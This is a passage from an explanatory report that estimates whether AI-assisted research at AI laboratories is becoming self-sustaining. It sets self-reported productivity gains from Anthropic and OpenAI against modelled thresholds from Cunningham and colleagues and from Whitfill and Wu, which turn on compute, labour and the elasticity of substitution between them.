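They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They take the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The last term is about 6.5, so a tenfold improvement in algorithms adds about 15 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

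Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. If AI provided no benefit at the start of that period, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, though the effect seems to be getting stronger.

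They consider the fourfold figure very likely to be too high. Even if it were correct, it would apply only to the engineers' work, and research also needs compute. If labour and compute have equal weights and compute is fixed, four times as much labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold at σ = 0.5 and 2.25-fold at σ = 2, or between 3% and 5% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. If that is right and the other values stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, below their estimate of the current gain.

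The laboratories' own measures all point upwards. Cunningham and colleagues collect these, and every figure in the table is self-reported:

| Company | Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Engineers' estimate of their productivity with Claude | about 4 times higher |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | about 8 times more |
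| Anthropic | How often Claude made a better research decision than a person | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run coding models internally | 100 times larger after six months |

None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. A programmer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and OpenAI's share could have started near zero. In a separate survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Self-reports can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. In a 2025 study, experienced programmers reported that AI tools had sped them up when the tools had actually slowed them down.

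### When AI systems supply the labour

If AI systems could do everything a researcher does, compute would supply both inputs. Whitfill and Wu write the total labour as

L = H + (A × K_inf) / c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute used to run AI researchers, and c determines how much compute each one needs. Better algorithms, with a higher A, let the same chips run more of them.

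When AI does nearly all the work, a thousandfold hardware speed-up could give a laboratory a thousand times as many experiments and a thousand times as many researchers to design them. Research effort would then rise a thousandfold, whatever the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and labour. If people supplied all the labour, effort would only double at σ = 0.5, so AI researchers add most when compute is a poor substitute for labour. Duplicated work would reduce the gain in progress, to about 32-fold if the duplication parameter λ were 0.5. If useful experiments have to match the size of frontier models, the laboratory would also have to use the extra compute for more experiments instead of a larger model.

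With a fixed supply of chips, the conditions for an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model depend on the elasticity, σ. If σ is above 1, the model allows an explosion when φ + λ is greater than 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1. They find this implausible because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers and no help from AI.

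AI systems that do research may also help architecture search less than other kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains for new architectures, which are harder to verify. They also show how uneven progress can limit total savings. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI improves only one of them, it can save at most half of the total.
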